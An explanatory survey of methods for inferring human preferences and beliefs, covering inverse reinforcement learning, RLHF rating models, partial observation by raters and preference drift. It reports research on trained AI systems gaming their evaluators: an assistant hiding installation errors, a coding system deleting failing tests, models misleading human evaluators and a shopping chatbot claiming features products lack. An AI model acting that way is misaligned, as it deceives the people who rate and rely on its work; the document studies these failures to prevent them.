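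**Different environments.** An experimenter can tell the drivers apart by swapping the destinations of the two roads. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) proves that an experimenter who can freely rearrange the consequences of actions needs only a small number of environments to recover a reward function, apart from its arbitrary zero and unit. The only possibility that experiments can't rule out is that the person cares about nothing, since such a person might behave in any way. Haoyang Cao and colleagues proved in 2021 that two environments are enough if their transition probabilities differ sufficiently.

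These results assume that the person knows how each environment works and wants the same things in both. A driver who has not heard about the roadworks will keep turning left and appear to like the road. Adding environments also doesn't help against Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because a planner can ignore the reward function in all of them. In practice, experimenters also can't redesign people's lives the way they can redesign a maze for a mouse.

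**Known rewards.** Sometimes it is fairly clear what people want, and the researcher can infer their beliefs instead. *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (Anderson, Rosen et al., 2025) examines where top professionals aim their serves: to the receiver's left, to the right or at the body. If the players were choosing optimally against each other, every serving strategy would give the same chance of winning the game. The data contradicted this, and for most of the elite servers the calculated best strategy won significantly more often than their own. The study assigns a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, so it attributes the servers' suboptimal choices to false beliefs about which serves work. If a player also chose serves to spare their shoulder for the next match, they would wrongly appear to have false beliefs. Because this method requires knowing the rewards in advance, it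 can help infer preferences only if the beliefs carry over to situations where the rewards are unknown.

**Proxies for beliefs.** Tsakas proposes a way to measure the woman's belief about her husband without assuming that money is worth the same to her whether or not he recovers. Suppose he is in a drug trial with a 50% chance of getting the drug and a 50% chance of getting a placebo. Once it is clear whether he has recovered, she has no reason to care which he got, so her bets on that question reveal her real beliefs. Tsakas supposes that she gives these answers:

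- If he recovers, there is an 80% chance that he got the drug.
- If he stays paralysed, there is a 40% chance that he got the drug.

Her overall probability that he got the drug must be 50%. The weighted average of 80% and 40% is 50% only if her probability that he recovers is 25%. Four fifths of that 25% is recovery on the drug, which leaves 5 percentage points for recovery on the placebo. Since he has a 50% chance of being on the placebo, her probability that he recovers without the drug is 5/50, or 10%.

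Suppose she was also indifferent about the insurance in the earlier example, with her husband's continued paralysis as the loss. An economist who assumed that money matters equally to her whether or not he recovers would have concluded that she gave him a 90% chance of recovery. She actually gave him a 10% chance, which implies that money is worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers.

The numbers are invented, but the method needs only two answers from her. It assumes that she has no stake in which treatment he got, that she accepts the 50% figure, and that the placebo doesn't change her view of his chances. Her choices could contradict some of these assumptions but never confirm them. It also assumes that she updates her beliefs by the rules of probability. An earlier version, Tsakas (2022), *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, suggests collecting further data to correct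 for people who don't. An assistant would have to ask for these bets, because a record of someone's purchases is very unlikely to contain them.

### Inferring beliefs and biases together with rewards

Other researchers try to infer a person's mistakes from the same behaviour as their preferences. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, define a range of possible people. Each has utilities for several restaurants, beliefs about which ones are open, a level of random noise and a discount rate. A present-biased person can be naive and fail to foresee future temptations, or sophisticated and plan around them. The method applies Bayes' rule:

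P(person | actions) ∝ P(actions | person) · P(person).

In one example, a pedestrian takes a long route to a vegetarian café instead of a shorter one past a doughnut shop. The pedestrian may be avoiding temptation. If the long route passes a closed noodle shop, they may instead have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed. The model assigns a probability to each explanation. When Evans and colleagues asked 71 people to explain walks like this one, the three types of explanation people found most plausible matched the model's top three.

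In another example, the pedestrian eats at the doughnut shop twice and at the café once. A model without present bias infers a preference for doughnuts. Evans and colleagues' model gives a 59% probability that the person prefers the café, and 54% of 50 human judges agreed. The margin of error on the human figure is 7 points, so the judges may have been evenly split. More importantly, nobody knows what the fictional pedestrian wanted, so agreement with human judges shows only that the model makes the same assumptions as people. Given Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, comparison with human judges may be the best available test, but it would carry over any misjudgements that people share.

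Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, infer false beliefs about how actions affect the world. They work in two stages:

1. A person performs tasks whose goals the researchers know. The algorithm searches for the transition beliefs under which the person's actions make the most sense.
2. The person performs a new task. The algorithm keeps the inferred beliefs fixed and works out what the person is trying to do.

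With only one training task, the algorithm can fit all of the person's behaviour with a model in which they believe every action leads straight to the goal. Reddy and colleagues therefore use several tasks, or require the person's beliefs to stay fairly close to reality.

In simulations, standard inverse reinforcement learning could not recover the rewards of a misinformed person, but it could when it used the inferred beliefs. Twelve people also played Lunar Lander, a video game about landing a spacecraft, and the inferred beliefs explained their actions better than the game's real physics did. The software used these beliefs to assist the players. It inferred where a player expected an action to take the craft, then chose the action that would actually take it there.

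The method depends on the tasks with known goals. Reddy and colleagues say that it could in principle work without them, but that finding the right beliefs would then usually be too difficult. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) goes further than Gong and Zhang, who estimate beliefs and rewards jointly. It trains a neural network to imitate the person's whole planning process, including its biases. This requires either some tasks with known rewards or the assumption that the person plans almost optimally.

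More recent work often models one kind of belief explicitly and takes the rest as given. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) writes out the joint probability of a person's goal and their beliefs over time, but simplifies the calculation by assuming that the person knows the true state of the environment. *MA-UITD* (2026) infers rewards from people who act at the same time and must each guess what the others will do. For example, a cyclist may brake at a crossing out of courtesy or because they expect a car not to stop. The method represents different theories of how people predict each other as different restrictions on these beliefs and keeps the form of the reward function the same, but a researcher still has to choose the theory.

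*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) applies the idea to people who judge an AI system without seeing everything it did. Suppose a programmer sees a report that all tests now pass. She thinks there is an 80% chance that the system fixed the code and a 20% chance that it deleted the failing tests, and she rates the result 7. A second report leaves her 60% confident of a fix, and she rates it 5. If her ratings are expected values, then

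0.8 · fixed + 0.2 · deleted = 7, and 0.6 · fixed + 0.4 · deleted = 5.

The solution is 9 for a fix and −1 for deleting the tests. A developer who didn't model her beliefs would conclude that reports of passing tests are worth 5 to 7, even when the system had deleted the tests. But the calculation assumes the 80% and 60% are known. If she was certain that the first report meant a fix, a fix is worth only 7 to her.

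In their 2026 survey, Rawat and Rust find relatively little work on how to tell whether people choose suboptimal actions because they can't find the best one or because their beliefs are wrong. The methods above have mostly worked in grid worlds, games and other small settings where a researcher can list the possible mistakes in advance.

### Route choices in Google Maps

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, Abueg and colleagues, 2023) shows what inverse reinforcement learning can do on a large scale without solving these problems. The study represented the world's roads as a decision process with 200 million states, in which each state is a stretch of road and each action is a turn. It then fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to the recorded trips. Fitting it took the equivalent of 1.4 years on a single graphics processor. The software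 recommends the route with the highest total reward.

They compared its recommendations with the routes people took on other trips. The baseline was the fastest route, adjusted by hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads.

| | Exact matches, baseline | Exact matches, learned reward | Reported relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, worldwide | 43% | 50% | 15.9% |
| Mopeds and scooters, nine test cities | 45% | 56% | 24.1% |

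The gain over the next-best inverse reinforcement learning method was much smaller, at 0.4% for driving and 0.2% for two-wheelers. Reward functions learned in one region did worse in other regions, which Barnes and colleagues attribute to local preferences.

Drivers' reasons for choosing a route hardly matter for recommending one. The roads in the test were the same as those in the training data, so any reward function that predicts the choices is sufficient. The reasons would matter to someone who wanted to know what drivers value. The trips came from people using the app's navigation, so their routes partly reflect the app's earlier recommendations. The model also uses travel times predicted from past traffic, regardless of what the drivers expected. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that some of the learned rewards will not match users' actual preferences.

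In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because it had a gate, although the gate was never closed. Drivers used the road anyway. The model had a separate parameter for each stretch of road, so it fitted their behaviour by giving the gated stretch a large positive reward, as if people enjoyed driving through it. This cancelled the error in the map and produced the right route. But if someone corrected the map and kept the learned reward, the software would send drivers out of their way to pass through the gate.

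## What people's stated comparisons express

Besides watching what people do, developers can show someone two outputs, or two short clips of an AI system at work, and ask which is better. A clip shows outcomes as well as actions, so the answer gives some evidence of whether the person wants those outcomes.

When a person says they prefer one clip to another, it may be unclear what they are comparing. They may be adding up the good and bad events in each clip, judging how sensible the decisions were, or predicting what will happen after each clip ends. The last two depend on the person's beliefs.

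### Four scoring models

Suppose a clip has T steps and runs from state s₀ to state s_T. Each model below gives the clip a score, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns the difference between two scores into the probability of choosing one clip over the other. V(s) is the total reward still to come from state s, and Q(s, a) is that total if the next action is a. The sums run over the steps in the clip.

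| Model | Score | What the person judges |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Σ r(s_t, a_t) | The events in the clip |
| Cumulative advantage | Σ [Q\*(s_t, a_t) − V\*(s_t)] | How close each action came to the best one available |
| Belief-based advantage | Σ [Q^b(s_t, a_t) − V^b(s_t)] | How each action compares with what the person expects of the agent |
| Bootstrapped return | Σ r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_T) | The events in the clip, plus what the person expects to follow |

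The asterisk means the agent acts as well as possible from then on, and b is the policy the person expects the agent to follow. Cumulative advantage is the negative of regret, so some researchers call the second model the regret model. In the last model, V is the person's own estimate, which may be wrong.

*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) illustrates the differences with a robot that has to reach a treasure quickly. To put numbers on the example, suppose the robot moves along a row of seven cells, starting in cell 2. The treasure is in cell 7 and is worth 10, and each step costs 1. Clip A shows the robot taking one step left, to cell 1, and clip B shows it taking two steps right, to cell 4.

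The rater wrongly believes that the row wraps around, so a robot that leaves cell 1 on the left reappears in cell 7. She therefore thinks that clip A leaves the robot one step from the treasure, with 10 − 1 = 9 still to come, and that clip B leaves it three steps away, with 10 − 3 = 7 still to come.

| Model | Mistaken rater: A, B | Rater who knows the map: A, B |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −1, −2 | −1, −2 |
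| Cumulative advantage | 0, −3 | −2, 0 |
| Belief-based advantage | 0, −3 | −2, 0 |
| Bootstrapped return | 8, 5 | 3, 5 |

The third row assumes that each rater expects the robot to take what she thinks is the shortest route. If the mistaken rater expected the robot always to go right, she would score A at −2 and B at 0, and would choose B despite her false map.

As things stand, she chooses A. Suppose that an AI system knows the real map and has to work out what she wants:

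- If it assumes partial return, it can't explain why two people with the same goal disagree. It has to conclude that steps to the left are worth more to her.
- If it assumes cumulative advantage and that she knows the map, it infers that something valuable lies at the left end.
- Belief-based advantage leads to the same mistake here, because it allows for her beliefs about the robot but not for her false map.
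- If it assumes bootstrapped return, it estimates r and V separately. It can conclude that she expects a lot from cell 1, while still wanting the treasure and disliking delay.

This separation is easier when the compared clips end in the same cell, because V then cancels. If two clips both end in cell 1 and one takes two more steps, their scores differ by 2 whatever she thinks lies beyond the edge.

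Marklund and Van Roy tested the method on two simulated people with the same goal in a five-by-five grid, one of whom believed that the grid wrapped around. The method recovered the same reward function from both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a lot for 25 cells. It learned faster when both clips in a comparison ended in the same place. The simulated people chose exactly as the model assumes, so the test doesn't show that real people do.

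### The Alignment Theorem

Marklund and Van Roy's Alignment Theorem gives conditions under which comparisons between clips reveal what a person wants in the long run. It has two axioms:

1. Some reward function represents the person's preferences between lotteries over endless futures. The person prefers the lottery with the higher expected total reward, in the limit as the discount factor approaches 1.
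2. The person prefers one clip to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following it. They imagine every future with the same policy and the same transition probabilities, which may be wrong. In these imagined futures, the starting state has no effect on how often the agent visits each state in the long run.

If both axioms hold, some pair of functions r and V represents the person's choices between clips. In every such pair, r also represents their preferences between futures. This is much better than having behaviour alone, which many reward functions fit, including some that fail when a road closes. But the result covers preferences between all possible clips, of any length, and a real rater judges only a small sample.

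The first axiom fails if the states leave out something the person cares about. For example, no reward function fits someone who wants dessert after the main course unless the state records what they have already eaten. The second axiom may fail for a person who thinks some mistakes are permanent, because then an early step affects where the agent ends up in the long run. The second axiom also fails for someone who scores only what is in the clip and ignores the future, but Marklund and Van Roy show that adding a fictitious state to the model solves that problem.

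The axioms also hold the person's beliefs fixed. If the mistaken rater watched the robot step left from cell 1 and hit a wall, she would probably revise her map. Marklund and Van Roy leave this kind of learning to future work.

### Judging decisions or judging results

The clip with the wall also shows where the bootstrapped model can go wrong. Suppose the rater doesn't revise her map. If she judges results, she sees that the robot has taken a step penalty and is still in cell 1. If she judges decisions, she gives the move an advantage of 0, the highest possible, because it was the right move according to her map. A system that assumes bootstrapped return would then treat pushing against the wall as free of any penalty and every route to the treasure as penalized, so its robot would push against the wall forever. Marklund and Van Roy acknowledge that none of the three models they compare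 recovers the goal if people score advantages using false beliefs.

It therefore matters which of these people do, and the evidence doesn't settle it. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) taught people a delivery game with rewards in dollars and collected 1,812 preferences from 50 of them. Their choices fitted regret better than partial return, so people seem to look beyond the events in the clip. But *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) points out that when every action has a certain outcome, as in that study, regret gives the same score as the change in expected return. The change in expected return is the bootstrapped return minus the value of the starting state, with state values computed for the best possible policy.

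The two measures differ when luck affects the outcome. In one of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' examples, a vehicle can enter a tunnel and come out at a random exit, one of which carries a 50-point penalty. If it enters and comes out at a good exit, the result is excellent even though the decision was poor.

Most of these distinctions disappear when a chatbot gives a single answer, because the clip has only one step. They matter more when people compare long conversations or long pieces of work by an AI agent.

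### What the rater thinks the agent can do

*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* introduces the belief-based model. In its main example, an agent can take a short path along a cliff or a longer, safer one. The rater sees only the first step of each, so she has to guess whether the agent will stay on the path.

Suppose that a short path along a cliff is worth 10 if the agent stays on it and −20 if the agent falls, and that a long path is worth 6. A rater who puts the chance of a fall at 5% values the short path at 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20 = 8.5, so she prefers it. If the real chance is 20%, the short path is worth only 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4, which is less than the long path. Her preference would be right for a more capable agent, but training on it teaches this agent to take the short path.

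The paper gives an upper bound of δ/(1 − γ) on the loss from such mistakes, where δ bounds how much the rater's beliefs can distort the comparison between two actions. The bound is the sum δ + γδ + γ²δ + …, which is the loss if the agent made the worst possible mistake at every step. With δ = 0.5, the bound is 5 when γ = 0.9 and 50 when γ = 0.99, so the guarantee weakens quickly as the future matters more. The bound can also be very loose. The rater at the cliff overvalues the short path by 4.5, which gives a bound of 45 when γ = 0.9, but the actual loss from her mistake is only 6 − 4 = 2.

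The paper also reports a study in which real people's beliefs about what an agent could do significantly affected their preferences. Simple interventions influenced those beliefs, so developers may be able to correct some of these mistakes by telling raters how capable the agent is. If the rater at the cliff learned that the agent falls 20% of the time, she would prefer the longer path.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

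So far the rater has seen the whole clip. A person who rates a software assistant often sees only a log or a final message. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, assume that such a rater averages over what might have happened. If o is what she sees, she scores it at

Σ B(τ | o) · G(τ),

where the sum runs over possible trajectories τ, B is the probability she gives each one, and G is its total reward.

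In their example, an assistant installs a graphics driver and can then try to install a second program, which may fail. It can also add a command that hides any error message. Suppose that a hidden failure is worse than a visible one by 1. Suppose also that when the log doesn't mention the second program, the rater thinks there is a 20% chance that the assistant hid a failure and an 80% chance that it never tried to install the program.

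| What happened | What the log shows | True value | Rater's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation succeeded | Success | 11 | 11 |
| Assistant stopped after the driver | Nothing | 1 | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−5) = −0.2 |
| Installation failed, error visible | Error | −4 | −4 |
| Installation failed, error hidden | Nothing | −5 | −0.2 |

If installation succeeds half the time, the honest approach is worth 3.5 on average and hiding errors is worth 3. By the rater's scores, however, hiding errors is worth 5.4, so standard training would teach the assistant to hide them. In general, if hiding a failure makes it worse by c, hiding it scores higher than honesty unless the rater's suspicion of a silent log exceeds 5/(5 + c), which is 83% here.

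Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. They also describe the opposite problem, overjustification, in which the assistant serves the rater less well in order to avoid being underrated, for example by filling the log with details the rater would rather not read. They prove that if each state always produces the same observation, and the policies that score best with the rater are not truly the best, the learned policy must have at least one of these faults.

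Knowing exactly what the rater believes would help only partly. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant used the command that hides errors, so the ratings determine only an average of the values of success with and without the command. A reward function could therefore fit all the ratings while putting a huge value on success with the command, and an assistant trained on it would always use the command. Lang and colleagues simulated four cases in which standard RLHF learned the wrong policy. Modelling the rater's beliefs fixed three of them, though they attributed one of those three successes to luck.

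Nobody can list a real person's probabilities for every possible trajectory, so *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* represents a belief as a short list of features that the rater thinks are present. In an early experiment, people watching a video thought that a robot hand had grasped a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. A developer who knew this could attribute their approval to "grasping the ball" instead of to the hand's actual position. The method can identify the value of every feature if the rater's beliefs vary enough between observations. The programmer's ratings could be solved for two unknowns because she was 80% confident in one report of passing tests and 60% confident in another. If she had been 80% confident in both, her ratings would have given the same equation twice. This work is theoretical, and its proposal to use large AI models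 to build the belief models is untested.

Experiments with people show that training can exploit what raters fail to notice. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), evaluators misjudged 42.9% of answers to a set of questions before the model's RLHF training and 58.5% afterwards. On programming tasks, their error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. They also accepted more wrong answers as correct, with the share on the questions rising from 41.0% to 65.1%.

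A rater may also see a whole conversation without knowing how its advice will turn out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, studied this with 200 people who shopped for products using a chatbot. Each person had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and rated the chatbot after deciding whether to buy and again after buyers had learned whether the product met the requirement.

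| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical for the two chatbots. They reflected what people expected to get, and the first chatbot had learned to raise expectations by claiming features that products didn't have. The second chatbot was trained on ratings given after a language model had simulated the consequences of each purchase. The simulation didn't depend on what the chatbot had said, so misleading the shopper didn't improve its ratings. A language model gave the training ratings in place of people. The human shoppers were making hypothetical purchases to meet requirements they had been given, and real buyers might have checked the claims more carefully.

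### How the question affects the answer

Ratings also depend on what people think the question is asking. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles that a rater can have, and gives wordings that suggest each one:

- "Which best fits company policy?" asks the rater to apply the designers' views.
- "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" asks for evidence about other people.
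- "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?" gives the rater a say in the decision.

Only the third is close to a question about what the rater wants, and someone who finds an answer harmless could still reply that most people would object to it. Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate dimensions. A developer could likewise separate beliefs from preferences by asking the programmer how likely she thinks it is that the system fixed the code, and then how good the result would be if it had. Her first answer would supply the probabilities that had to be assumed in the calculation above, though people can also be wrong about how confident they are.

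Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested how far developers can influence the way people compare clips. They told people the rewards in a game, so that what counted as a good outcome stayed the same, and tried three changes:

- When they displayed each clip's regret or partial return, people's choices closely followed whichever measure they saw. This isn't possible in practice, because it requires knowing the reward function already.
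- Training people to use one of the measures also worked well. In a follow-up with a new task, however, the training had no effect for one of the models, possibly because people were tired.
- Changing only the wording of the question had significant effects for some models in some settings.

A developer can therefore make answers easier to interpret by teaching people how to answer. The same result means a model that fits comparisons collected with one interface may not fit those collected with another.

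Some answers may not express a settled preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, review older experiments in which people chose one option but rated the other higher, or changed their choices when the order of presentation changed. They then looked for framing effects in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. They compared people's ratings within three pairs of prompts that the researchers judged to have the same meaning. Of the 281 pairs of ratings, 70.8% differed by 15 points or less, but 16.7% differed by more than 30. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls, and 0 to a differently worded request about manipulating boron levels and suppressing the automatic shutdown.

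Ghafouri and colleagues take this as a sign that people construct their preferences as they answer. But the person may have wanted to prevent reactor accidents in both cases and not realised that the second request described one. We can't tell from the ratings which explanation is right, because how harmful a response is depends on what would happen if someone followed the instructions. Asking the rater to predict what would happen, separately from the rating, would help.

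Inattention doesn't seem to explain all of the inconsistency, which persisted among people who passed attention checks. The inconsistency also doesn't simply average out. The less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower than the other half, and removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues have not tested whether removing these raters would produce a better reward model.

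Consistency checks also miss people who interpret a question differently from its author. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, and another emotionally supportive. Both can answer consistently, so a developer would have to ask them how they understand the word.

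## Telling a change of preference from noise

When raters judge the same request differently in two wordings, their answers may simply be noisy. When someone answers the same question differently a week later, there is another possibility, which is that their preference has changed. Three terms help to keep these apart:

- Response instability is the share of a person's answers to a repeated question that differ from their most common answer.
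- Model instability is the disagreement between models fitted separately to the answers a person gave in different sessions.
- A real change is a shift in the scores behind the answers, whether it comes from new beliefs, new final preferences or something else.

A person's answers can change even when their preference hasn't. Suppose someone always has an 80% chance of choosing option A over option B. If a researcher asks on two Mondays, the answers will differ with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%, although the person's preference is the same. We can learn even less from a single survey. Someone who chooses A once might always choose A, might choose it 80% of the time, or might have chosen B the week before.

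Repeating the question within a session also helps. If answers given minutes apart also differ 32% of the time, there is no sign of a change over the week. If they differ only 10% of the time, something probably changed between the sessions, unless people remembered their earlier answer.

### Who should get the kidney

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked members of the public which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney when only one was available. Each comparison listed eight features of each patient, including dependents, drinking, past violent crimes and the years of life a transplant would add. The five sessions were about two days apart, and each had 60 comparisons. Six scenarios came up twice in every session, with the patients and features reordered so that people would not recognise the repeats. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 completed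 at least three valid sessions and 132 completed all five.

Average response instability ranged from 6% to 20%, depending on the scenario. The measure pools repeats within and between sessions, so it doesn't separate noise from changes of preference.

People were less consistent when the choice was difficult for them. The researchers measured difficulty by how close the two patients' scores were in a Bradley-Terry model fitted to the person's other answers. Stability fell by 4.3 percentage points with each extra unit of difficulty. People who weighed more features or took longer to answer were also less consistent. Keswani and colleagues conclude that the instability is not just random noise. But under the Bradley-Terry formula, someone whose scores never changed would also be less consistent on difficult choices. They would choose the lower-scoring patient about 5% of the time when the scores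 differ by 3, and 27% of the time when they differ by 1.

The session models give better evidence of change. The researchers fitted a model to each person's answers in each session and used the models to predict 10,000 random comparisons. They corrected for agreement by chance, so if two models agree on 80% of comparisons and chance would give 50%, their score is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6. Agreement fell as the time between sessions grew, which constant noise around fixed preferences would not cause, but the correlation was weak (−0.12).

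### A control with fixed preferences

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) had earlier studied fewer people over more sessions in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*. They ran two experiments with up to ten sessions over two weeks, and analysed responses from 19 people in the first and 52 in the second. In the second experiment, people gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time in easy scenarios and 86–88% of the time in controversial ones. Only 5 of the 52 were perfectly consistent.

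Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main cause. In the controversial scenarios, people took longer over their unusual answers than over their usual ones. They could also go back after each choice, but did so less than 2% of the time.

The researchers also simulated people who followed a fixed rule without error, such as always favouring the patient who had waited longest and using other features only to break ties. They fitted models to the simulated answers just as they had to the real ones.

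| Average agreement between models of | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| The same simulated person in different sessions | 88% | 89% |
| The same real person in different sessions | 81% | 80% |
| Different real people | 75% | 73% |

The simulated people's preferences never changed, yet the models fitted to their sessions differed on about 12% of comparisons, because 60 answers are too few to recover the rule exactly. Fitting error of this size would account for more than half of the disagreement between a real person's sessions. The rest could be noise or real change. A simulated person with fixed scores and realistic noise would have helped separate the two.

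Boerstler and colleagues also point out that someone who is indifferent between two patients may choose differently on different occasions while following a stable policy. An AI system that imitates the choice from one day would then treat an arbitrary choice as a moral view.

### Possible reasons for the changes

Keswani and colleagues split their participants at the median of each measure, which gave four groups.

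| Answers to repeated scenarios | Session models | People | Pattern over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied increasingly on their most important feature |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Did the same, but used more features to begin with |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Kept weighing many features in much the same way |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Kept weighing many features, with large shifts in their importance |

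People in the first two groups may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have grown tired and taken a shortcut. Those in the third group may have faced more close decisions because they considered so many features. Those in the fourth may have thought through each case from scratch or answered partly at random. They spent less time on each choice than the third group did.

The evidence for large shifts in the fourth group is weaker than it looks. The measure sums the squared changes in each feature's estimated importance from one session to the next, so it never falls, and it rises faster when noisy answers make the estimates vary more.

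The groups also differed in how well AI models could predict their choices. A Bradley-Terry neural network trained separately for each person had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the fourth group than for the first. The gap was 5 points for a version of GPT-2, an early language model, trained on everyone's answers together. Some of this gap is unavoidable, because if someone chooses A 80% of the time, even a perfect model of their preferences will be wrong 20% of the time. But for the fourth group, the error rate also rose as people made more comparisons after the models were trained, and the increase was statistically significant in three of four tests. This suggests that some of these people's preferences did change.

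The study can't show how preferences change over months or years, and real decisions about patients might have produced different answers. Participants also never saw what happened to the patients they chose, so they couldn't learn from the results. Keswani and colleagues think that choices alone may never reveal why an individual changed, because they contain no reasons.

### Estimating a preference that moves

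The standard Bradley-Terry model assumes constant scores, but dynamic versions let them change over time. *A Spectral Approach for the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model* (2023) traces the idea to a 1994 analysis of sports results.

Suppose an assistant wants to track x, the difference between Alice's scores for a healthy meal and for a burger. The simplest assumption is that x follows a random walk, meaning that it moves by a small random amount between orders. Let ε be the variance of each move. The assistant keeps an estimate of x, called m, and a variance, v, that represents its uncertainty. After each order it makes four calculations:

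1. It adds ε to the variance, because x may have moved since the last order: v̄ = v + ε.
2. It works out the probability it gave to a healthy order: p = 1 / (1 + exp(−m)).
3. It reduces the variance, because the order provides information: v′ = v̄ / [1 + p(1 − p) · v̄].
4. It updates the estimate: m′ = m + v′ · (y − p), where y is 1 for a healthy meal and 0 for a burger.

This is the one-pair case of a player-rating method from *Simplified Kalman filter for online rating* (Szczecinski and Tihon, 2021). A Kalman filter is a standard way to track a changing quantity from noisy measurements.

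Suppose m = 1, v = 0.8 and ε = 0.2, and Alice orders a burger. The variance first rises to 0.8 + 0.2 = 1. The assistant had put the chance of a healthy order at 73%, so p(1 − p) is 0.197 and the new variance is 1/1.197 = 0.84. The new estimate is 1 + 0.84 × (0 − 0.73) = 0.39, so the estimated chance of a healthy order next time is 60%. If she had ordered the healthy meal, the estimate would have risen only to 1.22, because that order was less surprising.

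The result depends heavily on ε. The table compares this assistant with a slower one that assumes ε = 0.002 and starts with a variance of 0.098.

| Estimated chance that Alice's next order is healthy | Fast model (ε = 0.2) | Slow model (ε = 0.002) |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 73% | 73% |
| After one burger | 60% | 72% |
| After five burgers in a row | 26% | 66% |

If Alice's preference hasn't changed, she will order a burger 27% of the time, and the fast model's estimate will move too far each time she does. But she would order five burgers in a row in only about one of every 700 sets of five orders. After such a run, her preference has very probably changed, but the slow model still predicts a healthy order.

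A developer can choose ε by testing which value best predicts later orders. A larger value will predict better if orders a day apart resemble each other more than orders a month apart, but the assistant can't learn from any value of ε why Alice changed. The random walk may still describe her changes poorly, for example if she changes her diet overnight on a doctor's advice. *Pairwise Comparisons with Flexible Time-Dynamics* (2019) allows for other patterns of change.

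Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LATTE*, express the same trade-off in a formula for personalising language models. Suppose a user's preference moves by g each session, and each session gives a measurement of it with noise variance σ². To estimate the preference in session T, one can average all the earlier measurements or use only the latest. The expected squared errors, for a single number, are

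average: T²g²/4 + σ²/(T − 1); latest: g² + σ².

With ten past sessions and σ² = 1, the average has an error of 0.40 when g = 0.1, compared with 1.01 for the latest measurement. When g = 0.3, the average does worse, with an error of 2.82 compared with 1.09. A forecast that extends the trend avoids the lag if the drift is steady. On Amazon reviews, the paper's forecasting method scored 0.259 on a measure of word overlap with what users wrote, compared with 0.245 for the best alternative. The gain is small, and the measure reflects writing style as well as preferences.

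### Outdated preferences in AI assistants

Assistants that talk to the same person for months face this problem. For *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) collected 83,024 ratings of everyday preferences from 160 people over 13 weeks. Before a planned new experience, participants rated six preferences it might affect, then rated them again two weeks later. After 17.5% of the experiences that went ahead, two to five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. With a two-point threshold, the figure was 45.7%.

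It is unclear how many of these changes the events caused. The calculation leaves out delayed or cancelled events, which could have shown how often ratings move this much when the event doesn't take place. The participants were also unusual, since 87% worked in data annotation or AI training.

The researchers used these figures to build a test with simulated users. One user likes Socratic discussion but comes to prefer direct advice after becoming a chief executive, and never mentions the change in preference. A model is given six months of conversation and has to pick which of five replies suits the user now. The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, was right 52.8% of the time. When a preference had changed, an average of 29.2% of the models' wrong answers matched the old preference, compared with the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly across the four wrong options. The models were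 only 2.7 percentage points less accurate on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, so most of their errors had causes other than missing the change.

In a version of the test that included only the relevant conversations, two newer models answered 200 questions about changed preferences. GPT-6 Astra scored 27% and Gemini 4 Argon 58%. When the user stated the change in one extra sentence, their scores rose by 22 and 11 points respectively, so the models could use a stated preference more easily than they could infer one from a life event. Such inferences are uncertain for people too. In a check of 60 questions, a majority of the human annotators agreed with the intended new preference on 87% of them. A real person who becomes chief executive might still enjoy Socratic discussion, so an assistant may do better to ask whether the preference has changed.

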